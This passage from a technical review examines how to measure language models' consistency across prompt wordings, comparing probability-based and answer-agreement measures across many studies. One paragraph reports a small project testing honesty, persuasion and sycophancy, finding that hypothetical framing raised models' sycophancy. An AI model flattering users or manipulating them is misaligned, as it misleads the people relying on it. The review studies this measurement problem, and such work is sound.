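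First-token probabilities can also overstate a model's support for an answer. When a model gave the right answer substantial first-token probability but still got the question wrong, about 80% of its replies began with a token that fitted the right answer and then continued differently, for example as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers both names, so it can't all be counted as support for Adam Smith.

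### Replies that don't begin with a label

Scoring the letters A to D avoids the problem of synonyms but assumes that the model would start its answer with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 414 opinion-survey questions about public issues. It compared the most probable option letter with the choice in the model's written reply, which a trained classifier extracted. The two differed 66% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13% for the 70-billion one. Refusals account for part of this mismatch, since the smaller model refused to answer up to about half the questions. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six tested but didn't remove it.

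The most probable answer can even come from the prompt template. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the letters. The researchers exposed the problem by shuffling the options. With the options in a fixed order, a model that favored C in this way would have looked very consistent.

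Letter probabilities can also exaggerate inconsistency. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, reordered the options of MMLU questions several times and computed the entropy of the resulting answers, so that zero means the same answer every time:

| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Entropy of letter answers | Entropy of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
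| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The two methods agree for Mistral, whose letters usually matched its written answers. For the other models, the letters varied considerably more than the written answers. Typing errors and swapped words produced the same pattern with smaller numbers. The written answers were still far from stable, so a good part of the sensitivity to option order was real.

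The contrast was even larger on the opinion questions, where the small Llama 2 had an entropy of 1.19 for its letters and 0.41 for its written answers. The lower entropy of the written answers is weak evidence of steady opinions, because consistent refusals also lower it.

These models are from 2023 and early 2024, but later models show the mismatch too. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable first token was an option label at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was a label on 9.5% of MMLU questions and only 2.4% of questions in SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For Qwen-2-7B, the figures were 86% and 96%. The first token can also match a label without being the model's answer, as in the reply "A possible answer could be C", which starts with "A" but chooses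 C.

They solve this by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reading the probabilities of the next token. The most probable token was then a label on 99% of MMLU questions for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only 41% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The accuracy of option scoring on MMLU rose from 63% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34% to 72% for Gemma-2-9B.

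Starting the model's answer with a fixed opening makes letter probabilities easier to interpret. But the probabilities then apply to a model that has already begun to answer, so they can't show whether it would refuse. The opening is also part of the template, and a different one might give different probabilities.

### What rescaling hides

Researchers usually rescale the option probabilities to sum to one, which discards their original total. Some invented figures for a question with two options show why the total matters:

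| Prompt | A | B | Everything else | Rescaled A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.20 / 0.80 |

After rescaling, prompts 1 and 2 have identical distributions, so their divergence is zero. But the model will almost always begin with a letter under prompt 1 and almost never under prompt 2, where it might refuse instead. Between prompts 2 and 3, the model's preference appears to reverse, with a divergence of 0.28 bits, although only 0.6% of the probability has moved.

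Keeping "everything else" as a third outcome raises the divergence between prompts 1 and 2 to 0.72 bits and lowers the divergence between prompts 2 and 3 to 0.003 bits. But "everything else" is not a single answer. If the model opens with "Sure" under prompt 2 and then picks A, it has given the same answer as under prompt 1, and the 0.72 bits reflect only a difference in wording. The simplest precaution is to publish the total probability of the answer options for each prompt next to the divergence, and to read some of the written replies wherever that total is low.

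When a question has a clear answer, the ranking of the options can be informative even if their total probability is low. Llama-3.1-8B rarely had a label as its most probable first token on SciQ, but choosing the most probable label still gave the right answer 97% of the time. There is less reason to trust the ranking on opinion questions, where the model may have no settled answer and a strong tendency to say something else first.

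*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still uses rescaling. It computes answer distributions for survey questions from the 20 most probable first tokens, keeping only the option letters. A letter missing from those 20 receives a share of the leftover probability, up to the probability of the least likely letter that did appear. For example, if A is in the top 20 with probability 0.003, B is missing and the leftover probability is 0.01, then B is also given 0.003. The model then looks evenly divided between A and B, even if B's true probability is close to zero. If no usable letter appears, every option gets the same probability. A model that began every reply with "As an AI" could therefore look undecided under every wording, and the divergence between wordings would be zero, indicating perfect consistency.

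### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the scoring method accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers had attributed to the models. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared option scoring on the open models with a second method, in which the model wrote its answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct one.

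The difference was dramatic on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under option scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the open models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between two templates, which is 1 when they put the models in the same order, changed as follows:

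| Benchmark | Option scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, these correlations are coarse, since swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. But the direction is the same on all three benchmarks.

The templates help to explain why option scoring did so badly. Five of the 12 require the model to open with words other than the bare label, such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is". If the scorer measures the label's probability straight after the prompt, a model that follows these instructions perfectly will give it almost none. Four other templates number the options instead of lettering them. Gemma-2's lowest accuracy was 0.25, the same as guessing among four options, which is consistent with the labels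 carrying no information under some templates.

Differences between models also fit this explanation. Accuracy varied much more under option scoring for every open model except Qwen-2, which was also the model that usually began its answers with a valid label in the experiments by Cappelletti and colleagues. Gemma-2 gained more from a fixed opening than any other model they tested. So the results of Hua and colleagues are strong evidence against scoring labels under templates that prompt for something else. They don't show that option scoring would be equally unstable if every template ended with "Answer:" and the model were likely to write a letter next.

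The problem also does not require a model as judge. MATH, a set of competition problems, has a rule-based checker that simplifies expressions and tests whether two are equivalent. With this checker, the rank correlation was 0.96, the same to two decimals as with the judge. The grader must recognise a correct answer in whatever form it arrives, and for mathematics a careful program can do that.

The study also measures the stability of accuracy rather than of answers. As the TruthfulQA results showed, accuracy can stay steady while answers to individual questions change.

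Hua and colleagues provide some evidence on individual questions. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's written answers to 50 questions, each asked under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. They describe the effect of templates as minimal, which is fair for a single change of template, since 27% of questions would be affected if each template had just an independent 2.6% chance of producing a verdict that differs from the rest. But 27%, or 48% for GPQA Diamond, is a lot for someone who wants to know whether a model can be relied on to answer a particular question the same way.

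### Which measures the criticism reaches

Scoring only the listed options can miss what the model would actually answer. For example, the multiple-choice part of ValueConsistency asks about controversial topics, and models sometimes refuse such questions. A probability distribution over the option letters can't show a refusal unless refusing is one of the options. The open-ended part avoids this problem.

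How much the error distorts a consistency score depends on what varies within the prompt set. Changing the template can drastically change the probability that the model starts its answer with a label, and this looks like inconsistency. Rewording only the question probably changes that probability less, so more of the error will be common to all the prompts. The score may then fairly measure how stable the model's letter preferences are, even if those preferences differ from its written answers. Comparing the letter preferences with the written answers on a few hundred questions would show whether they differ.

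The MoralChoice survey didn't use option scoring. Its errors come from sampled replies that the matching rules misread or discard.

POSIX is less exposed to these problems because it takes the responses the model wrote and scores them under the other prompts. It needs no list of options or rescaling, and there is no label that could differ from the model's reply. Hua and colleagues cite the work of Chatterjee and colleagues as an example of the heuristic evaluation they criticise, but POSIX doesn't depend on recognising correct answers. Its score can still change when the model words the same answer differently. In the white-lie example, the response "No" has a probability of 0.6 under its own prompt and 0.2 under the other, a log ratio of 1.10, although the advice is the same. A researcher who wants to measure only the stability of the answer has to group responses by meaning first.

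### Do probabilities and answers diverge as models grow?

A more radical alternative to option scoring removes the question altogether. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, such as "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by the option. They scored each statement on its own, without the question, instructions or other options, and took the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token as the tested model's choice. For comparison, they gave the tested model the original question and had it write the letter of its answer.

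They did this for 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on about 89,000 questions from ten datasets. The accuracy of statement ranking rose slowly with model size and then levelled off, and instruction tuning made little difference. The accuracy of written answers rose steeply with size. Small models often did better by ranking statements than by writing answers, while large models did much better by writing answers. Written answers overtook statement ranking at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

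In a control experiment with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues scored the options in the ordinary way, after a prompt containing the question and all the options. Accuracy then rose with model size much as it did for written answers, with no significant difference between the slopes. The divergence therefore concerns statements scored without their question, although the paper's title could suggest that it applies to log-likelihoods in general. The control doesn't show that option scoring and written answers are interchangeable, because the correlation between their accuracies across models was only 0.54.

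Bondielli and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly improves a model's ability to turn weak preferences into a definite choice, and changes the preferences themselves little. They point out that a model's two best statements usually had nearly the same perplexity, which is the exponential of minus the average log-likelihood per token. The perplexities are close partly because of the averaging. If two 20-token statements differ in one token, and the model assigns that token ten times the probability in one as in the other, their perplexities differ by only about 12%. A strong preference between answers can therefore look weak when the statements share most of their tokens.

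Ranking statements by likelihood is also harder than picking from four options shown side by side, because a statement's likelihood depends partly on how common its words are and how naturally it reads. These factors have little to do with knowledge, and they mean that stable likelihoods for a statement can't stand in for stable answers to the corresponding question. Bondielli and colleagues measured accuracy with only one wording of each statement, so it remains untested whether rewording changes statement rankings more or less than it changes written answers. They also aimed to exclude models that reason before answering, whose first token may come long before the choice.

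## How do measures based on answer agreement work, and when do the two kinds conflict?

Measures of answer agreement count how many answers to a prompt set are the same and ignore their probabilities, so they work with any model that returns text. They can rank two cases in the opposite order from a measure that uses log-likelihoods.

### Counting matching answers

Suppose a model answers ten wordings of a question with nine "yes" and one "no". The share of the most common answer is 0.9. Another option is pairwise agreement, the chance that two different prompts picked at random from the set have the same answer. If answer $k$ appears $n_k$ times among $n$ prompts, this is

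$$A = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k} n_k (n_k - 1).$$

Ten prompts make 90 ordered pairs. In the nine-to-one case, 72 of them (9 × 8) match, so the pairwise agreement is 0.80. For a five-to-five split, the share is 0.5 and the pairwise agreement is 40/90, or 0.44.

The share is easier to explain, but pairwise agreement is better for comparing prompt sets of different sizes. If a model answered by tossing a fair coin, its expected pairwise agreement would be 0.5 for any number of prompts. Its expected share would be 0.75 with two prompts and 0.62 with ten, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance, and its lead is a larger fraction of a small set. A model can therefore have a higher share just because a researcher tested fewer wordings.

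Entropy can also be computed from answers alone. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had models classify texts under 30 wordings of the task description. For each text, they computed the entropy of the 30 predicted labels and divided it by the logarithm of the number of possible labels. They call the resulting score, which ranges from 0 to 1, sensitivity. With two possible labels, a nine-to-one split scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1. With six possible labels, an even split between two of them scores 0.39, so scores from tasks with different numbers of labels are not directly comparable.

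This is the entropy of a pooled distribution, as in the MoralChoice survey, but each wording contributes one label instead of a set of probabilities. A single label has no entropy, so all of the pooled entropy comes from disagreement between wordings.

The score needs no answer key, so it is useful for finding weak points in a prompt. One task was to sort questions into six categories by what they ask for. The ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama 3 70B all asked about dates, such as "When was Hiroshima bombed?", and the model chose the right category, "Number", in 152 of 300 answers. Errica and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that questions about dates belong to that category. The model then got 259 of the 300 right, and sensitivity fell for all ten questions.

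They use "consistency" differently, to mean the similarity between the pooled distributions of two different texts that have the same correct label. A model that guesses at random scores close to 1, because its guesses are distributed the same way for every text. Their consistency score is therefore informative only alongside the sensitivity.

### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would occur even if the answers had nothing to do with the questions. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, subtracts this chance agreement. If $\bar{A}$ is the average pairwise agreement over all questions, and $q_k$ is the overall share of answer $k$ across all questions and prompts, then

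$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{A} - E}{1 - E}, \qquad E = \sum_k q_k^2 .$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two invented models show how it can mislead. Each answers many yes-or-no questions under ten wordings, and each splits nine to one on every question:

| More common answer | Overall share of "yes" | Pairwise agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
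|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on half the questions, "no" on the others | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" on every question | 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

Both models are equally stable on each question, but kappa suggests worse-than-chance agreement for the one that mostly says "yes". This is unfair if "yes" is the right answer to nearly every question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) left out kappa because of this known paradox and reported pairwise agreement instead.

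Still, a low kappa is a useful warning if the correct answers are a mixture of yes and no. A coin that lands on "yes" 90% of the time would produce nearly the same answers as the second model, so there is no sign that the model responds to the questions at all. Oesterheld's correction, which divides inconsistency by how much a model's ratings vary overall, serves a similar purpose. If a model gives one answer to everything, kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

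Other measures of association between answers have the same problem. *Compared to What?* tested the correlation between a model's yes-or-no answers under two wordings and their mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about the other. For one of the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer for 99 of 100 patients. In simulations based on this case, neither measure detected an effect, however large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence kept its full sensitivity because it is computed from the probabilities for each patient separately.

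### Stable but wrong

Without a correction for chance, a model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, with a share and pairwise agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0.

Hejabi and colleagues' results include a probable example. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a pairwise agreement of 85% on both StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, was 85 on StoryCloze and only 11 on WiC. We would expect this from a model that gives nearly every WiC question the same label. Hejabi and colleagues report F1 alongside agreement to catch such cases.

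Other measures include correctness in the score itself. The PromptSensiScore of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, is the average difference in performance between two prompts for the same question. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the answer to prompt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the score for a question with $n$ prompts is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j| .$$

This is one minus the pairwise agreement between the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". With 12 prompts, one wrong answer gives 0.17 and three give 0.41. Twelve wrong answers give 0, even if they are all different, and so do twelve correct ones.

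This affects comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 80% on average and had a PromptSensiScore of 0.15. Llama 3 70B solved 71% and looked more robust, with a score of 0.07. But Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama tended to fail its hard problems under every template, whereas GPT-4o often solved hard problems under some templates and not others. A user who can try several prompts and test the resulting code would probably prefer GPT-4o, despite its worse PromptSensiScore.

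One remedy is to count each distinct wrong answer as its own category, as Faghih and colleagues did for two sets of mathematics problems. Their stronger models looked more stable when the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", but counting the numerical answers separately revealed more variation.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measures how much a model's accuracy varies between three wordings of a multiple-choice question, testing each wording with the options in eight different orders. The score, XParaCon, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so one extra point means half as much variation. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.4, which correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.22 and 0.09.

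However, Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been perfect for one or two of the three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of the ten models tested, and this selection must explain part of the gap. XParaCon also shares the weakness of the PromptSensiScore. On mathematics questions, Mistral 7B scored higher for consistency than Llama 3.1 8B (2.7 against 1.9), although it got only 34% right compared with Llama's 74%.

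### Matching free text

Two open-ended answers are rarely identical, so a researcher needs a rule for when they count as the same. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, keep pairwise agreement but replace the check for identical answers with a function $f$ that compares meanings:

$$A_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} f(y_i, y_j).$$

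If $f$ is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, the measure is ordinary pairwise agreement. The function $f$ can also be a paraphrase detector or an entailment classifier, which is applied to each pair in both directions.

The choice of matching function largely determines the consistency score. Raj and colleagues tested GPT-3 on paraphrased TruthfulQA questions. Agreement among its answers was 92% by a general similarity measure, 62% by a paraphrase detector and 30% by word overlap. A model with only 125 million parameters scored 91% by the similarity measure but 28% by the paraphrase detector. Similar answers can still contradict each other, for example when they differ only by a "not". Raj and colleagues warn that any error in the matching function becomes an error in the consistency score.

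A matching function may also fail to sort answers into clear groups. It might match "about 1900" with "1905" and "1905" with "1910", but not "about 1900" with "1910". Pairwise agreement is then still defined, but the share of the most common answer isn't, because it is unclear how many different answers there are.

Language models can also do the matching. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B judged whether two answers from Llama 3.1 8B conveyed the same core information. The smaller model answered from documents retrieved by a search component, and paraphrased questions often led to different documents. Keeping the documents fixed made the answers more consistent, though some variation remained. Agreement measured on a whole system like this can't be attributed to the language model alone.

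Random sampling also lowers agreement. When the 125-million-parameter model sampled its words instead of always taking the most probable one, its score with the paraphrase detector fell from 28% to 6%. GPT-3's score fell less, from 62% to 54%. Some of this disagreement would appear even if the prompt never changed. If a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, two sampled answers to the same prompt match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Researchers who use sampled answers therefore need to compare agreement between wordings with agreement between repeated runs of one wording.

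### Three pairs of prompts

Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and we give it three pairs of prompts with different probabilities of A. The model always gives its more probable answer, except in the row on sampling. For the PromptSensiScore, A is the correct answer.

| Measure | P(A) = 0.90 and 0.60 | P(A) = 0.52 and 0.48 | P(A) = 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | A, A | A, B | A, B |
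| Share of the most common answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the answers (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PromptSensiScore | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that two sampled answers match | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pooled probability of A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| POSIX index | 0.41 | 0.08 | 2.94 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.49 |

Semantic matching would give the same results as pairwise agreement because the answers are single letters. Fleiss' kappa is missing because it needs each answer's overall share across many questions.

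Every measure except pooling detects inconsistency when the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.05. Answer agreement ranks the other two pairs in the opposite order from the POSIX index and the divergence, because it depends only on whether the probability crosses 0.5. The same reversal occurred with the similar yes/no distributions earlier.

Which ranking is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. A user who asks once and gets the model's most probable answer sees A under either wording if A's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, the answer depends on the wording, so answer agreement is the right measure for this user. If the system samples its answers, the probabilities also matter to users.

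Probabilities are better than agreement for estimating the model's disposition, meaning how strongly it leans towards A. If the probability of A is 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under the other, the model has almost no preference under either. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, it seems to have a strong preference under one wording and a weak one under the other. Agreement also gives a score of 0 to both the near tie and the reversal from 0.95 to 0.05, though only the reversal is evidence of conflicting preferences.

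Repeated sampling can recover most of the missing information from answers alone. With two possible answers, the squared difference between the two prompts' probabilities of A equals the chance that two samples from the same prompt match, averaged over both prompts, minus the chance that samples from different prompts match. It is 0.09 for the first pair in the table, 0.002 for the second and 0.81 for the third, which ranks the pairs in the same order as the divergence. This method needs many replies per prompt, because small differences are hard to estimate from a few samples.

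### How often do they disagree?

When a model is confident, the two kinds of measure should usually agree, because an answer's probability has to fall a long way from 0.95 before another answer becomes more probable. Zhuo and colleagues found this pattern in three models on common-sense questions. The questions with the most stable verdicts across 12 prompts also had the highest average probability for the most probable answer.

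*Compared to What?* reanalyzes medical prompts and compares the measures on the same data. For each measure, it runs 24 tests of whether a meaningful edit had a larger effect than a matched paraphrase. The rate of changed answers showed one significant effect, from adding expressive language to questions about managing at home. The Jensen-Shannon divergence showed that effect and another, on whether the patient should visit a clinic. Neither the mutual information nor the correlation between answers showed a significant effect.

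Simulations in the same paper also showed that the divergence detects moderate effects much more often than answer-based measures do. Answer-based measures lose information because they reduce each set of probabilities to one answer before comparing. Averaging is not the cause, according to the paper, since the divergence is an average too. But the divergence can also detect effects too small to change many answers, as with the gender swaps in the biographies.

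### Recent results from answer agreement

Objective questions have one correct answer, while belief-style questions ask for an opinion. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether models answer the two kinds equally consistently. They used three sets of objective questions and three of opinions or values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. Models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) had to choose one labelled option, with random sampling switched off. The measure was the share of the most common answer, computed separately for each kind of change to the prompt:

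| Change to the prompt | Objective | Belief-style | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

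Belief-style questions were less stable under every kind of change. But option order and layout accounted for about two thirds of the average gap, and replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference. The main risk in surveying a model's political views or values is therefore how the survey presents the options. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer to a belief-style question should not count as a stable belief unless it stays the same under these changes.

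The reported size of the option-order effect may be inaccurate. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer through each reordering "when one exists", but opinion questions have no correct answer. If they compared the chosen letters on those questions rather than the options the letters stood for, a model that always picked the same opinion would look inconsistent. The share is also not corrected for chance, so it tends to be lower for questions with more options, which could affect the comparison because the surveys use different response scales. Kamal and colleagues identify the models only by family. Their test also required a choice, so it doesn't show how often the models would have declined to give an opinion.

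Hejabi and colleagues tried to raise agreement by training the model without using correct answers. They put each question into 4 to 15 templates and found the label with the highest length-normalised log-likelihood under each. The training target was the label that ranked first under more than half of the templates. One part of the training made this majority label more probable under every template. Another part applied to templates where the model was less confident or chose a different label, and moved the probabilities closer to those under the templates where it chose the majority label most confidently.

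Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on its own consensus raised its average pairwise agreement on 11 classification datasets from 66.9% to 78.5% and its average F1 by 8.9 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 14.2 points of agreement and 8.0 of F1. Training on one dataset usually helped on others too. The gains were small or absent on WiC and two other datasets where the majority label was often wrong, which shows the risk of training on a model's own consensus.

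Training Qwen on the majority label alone raised agreement by 11.7 points, about as much as the full method (11.6). The part of the full method that aligned the probabilities may still have brought them closer together, but pairwise agreement can't show this because it compares only the top label under each template. A Jensen-Shannon divergence computed from the same log-likelihoods could show it with almost no extra computation.

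Tests of misaligned behaviour also need to separate the effect of wording from chance. A five-day project in 2026 tested 14 models on reworded prompts from tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers made 26 variations of each prompt and ran each variation four times and the original 20 times. A language model judged the replies.

The results were mostly noise. A model's general capability was not clearly related to its sensitivity to wording, and deeper changes did not reliably have larger effects than formatting changes. In the sycophancy test, however, the variations changed almost every model's score by more than rerunning the original did. Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy, especially in less capable models.

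The noise is unsurprising in such a small experiment. The honesty and persuasion tests had two base prompts each, so each variation produced eight yes-or-no verdicts per model. If the true rate was near 50%, the standard error was about 18 percentage points, so all but large changes in behaviour would have been hard to detect.

### Choosing a measure

The table compares the measures for one question with $n$ prompts. The computation listed for the last two rows assumes single-token options whose probabilities are available. If the probabilities are not available, a researcher has to estimate them from several replies to each prompt.

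| Measure | Access needed | Cost | What it can detect | Use on free text | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, pairwise agreement, entropy of answers | Answers | $n$ replies | A changed answer | Only after matching or grouping answers | Gives a perfect score to a model that always says the same thing |
| Fleiss' kappa | Answers to many questions | $n$ replies per question | Agreement beyond chance | Only after grouping answers | Low or undefined when one answer dominates |
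| PromptSensiScore | Answers and a way to grade them | $n$ replies, plus grading | A change in correctness or quality | Yes, with a judge | Counts steady errors as robustness |
| Semantic matching | Answers and a matching model | $n$ replies and up to $n(n-1)$ comparisons | A changed meaning | Yes | Passes on the matching model's errors |
| POSIX index | Log-likelihood of any response under any prompt | $n$ replies and $n(n-1)$ scorings | A shift in the probability of a response | Yes | Counts changes in phrasing or layout as changes in the answer |
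| Pooled distribution | Probabilities of the options | $n$ model runs | The overall preference and its strength | Only after sorting sampled replies into choices | Confuses indifference with opposite answers unless the entropy is split |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Probabilities of the options | $n$ model runs | Any shift between the options | Only after sorting sampled replies into choices | Gives a good score to a model with no preference, and misses replies outside the options |

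## Do consistency scores match human judgement or correctness?

Consistency scores can be checked against people's judgements of whether a model's answers mean the same thing, or against an answer key that shows whether they are right. If answer agreement or log-likelihoods matched either standard, it would be easier to choose between them. Chatterjee and colleagues used neither standard to validate POSIX, and the people in the ValueConsistency study answered questions but did not judge the models' answers.

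A consistency score that conflicts with human judgement may not be measuring consistency at all. A score may still measure consistency well if it is unrelated to correctness, but then it can't be used to detect errors.

### How people rated repeated answers

In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu and colleagues used 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that people had typed into chatbots. They divided the prompts among three open models with three to nine billion parameters and ran each prompt ten times. On a six-point scale, 2,976 people rated how similar in meaning two replies to the same prompt were. Each person rated five pairs, and each pair received at least five ratings. The researchers dropped each pair's highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. A reply's consistency is its average similarity to the other nine, and a prompt's consistency is the average over its ten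 replies.

They compared these human scores with two kinds of automatic score. One kind compares the texts of the ten replies, and the best of these measured similarity of meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The other kind uses the token probabilities of a single reply. For each token, the researchers took its probability, its log-probability, the entropy of the distribution it came from, and a ratio based on the gaps between the highest logits. The mean, sum, minimum and maximum of each quantity over the reply gave 16 scores. These are some of the best:

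| Score for a single reply | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.75 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.71 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.70 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.70 |
| Mean ratio of logit gaps | 0.37 |

No single score did as well as the sentence encoder, but a weighted sum of all 16 scores matched it, both per reply and per prompt. The paper gives correlations of 0.82 for the weighted sum and 0.81 for the encoder, but doesn't state whether these are per reply or per prompt. The weighted sum needs less compute because it can score a reply without generating others for comparison.

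However, the comparison favours the combination, because the researchers fitted its weights to the human ratings but used the encoder unchanged. They tested the combination on replies left out of the fitting, but they don't say in the main text whether they left out all ten replies to a prompt together. If they didn't, they tested the combination on replies to prompts whose other replies they had used to set the weights.

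Some of the correlation may also come from mixing two kinds of prompt. People rated replies to story questions about one level more similar on the scale than replies to chatbot prompts, and the story replies were also much shorter. A score that only separated short factual replies from long open-ended ones would therefore correlate with the ratings. When the two kinds are considered separately, the text-based scores mostly correlated less with the ratings on chatbot prompts than on story questions. For Llama, the encoder's correlation with the ratings of individual pairs was 0.91 on story questions and 0.70 on chatbot prompts.

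### From repeated answers to different prompts

The ten replies in each group all answer the same prompt, so the study did not test whether answers stay consistent when a prompt is reworded. Its results may not apply to agreement across prompts, since a model that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another would get a perfect rating for each prompt.

Raj and colleagues asked three volunteers whether the two answers in each of 903 pairs, given to reworded TruthfulQA questions, had the same meaning. The volunteers agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). The answers came from a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Agreement scores from an entailment classifier had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human labels, compared with 0.52 for a paraphrase detector and 0.32 for word overlap. This supports using entailment to match answers, at least for that model. The study included no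 log-likelihood measure.

Human ratings of the answers can't fully validate log-likelihood measures, because raters see only the text and can't notice a shift in probability that leaves the text unchanged. A better test of such a shift is whether it predicts a changed answer when the question is reworded in ways not used to compute the score.

### Agreement and correct answers

If a question has one right answer and a model answers two paraphrases of it differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. A model that gives one answer to six of ten paraphrases and another answer to the other four can therefore be right on at most six. But a model can also give the same wrong answer to all ten.

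*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness. Participants from a graduate computer science course ran GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, 50 times on each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was correct.

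The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and test, but it ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. It was mostly higher on AIME, probably in part because a model that is guessing rarely hits the same number repeatedly, whereas with four options some agreement is inevitable. These are results for GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Majority answer wrong | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
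|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Keeping only the high-agreement answers would lower GPT-4.1's error rate from 52% to 48%, so agreement among its answers barely predicted errors. The same filter would lower mini's error rate from 48% to 36%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer a frontier model, though Ding calls it one.

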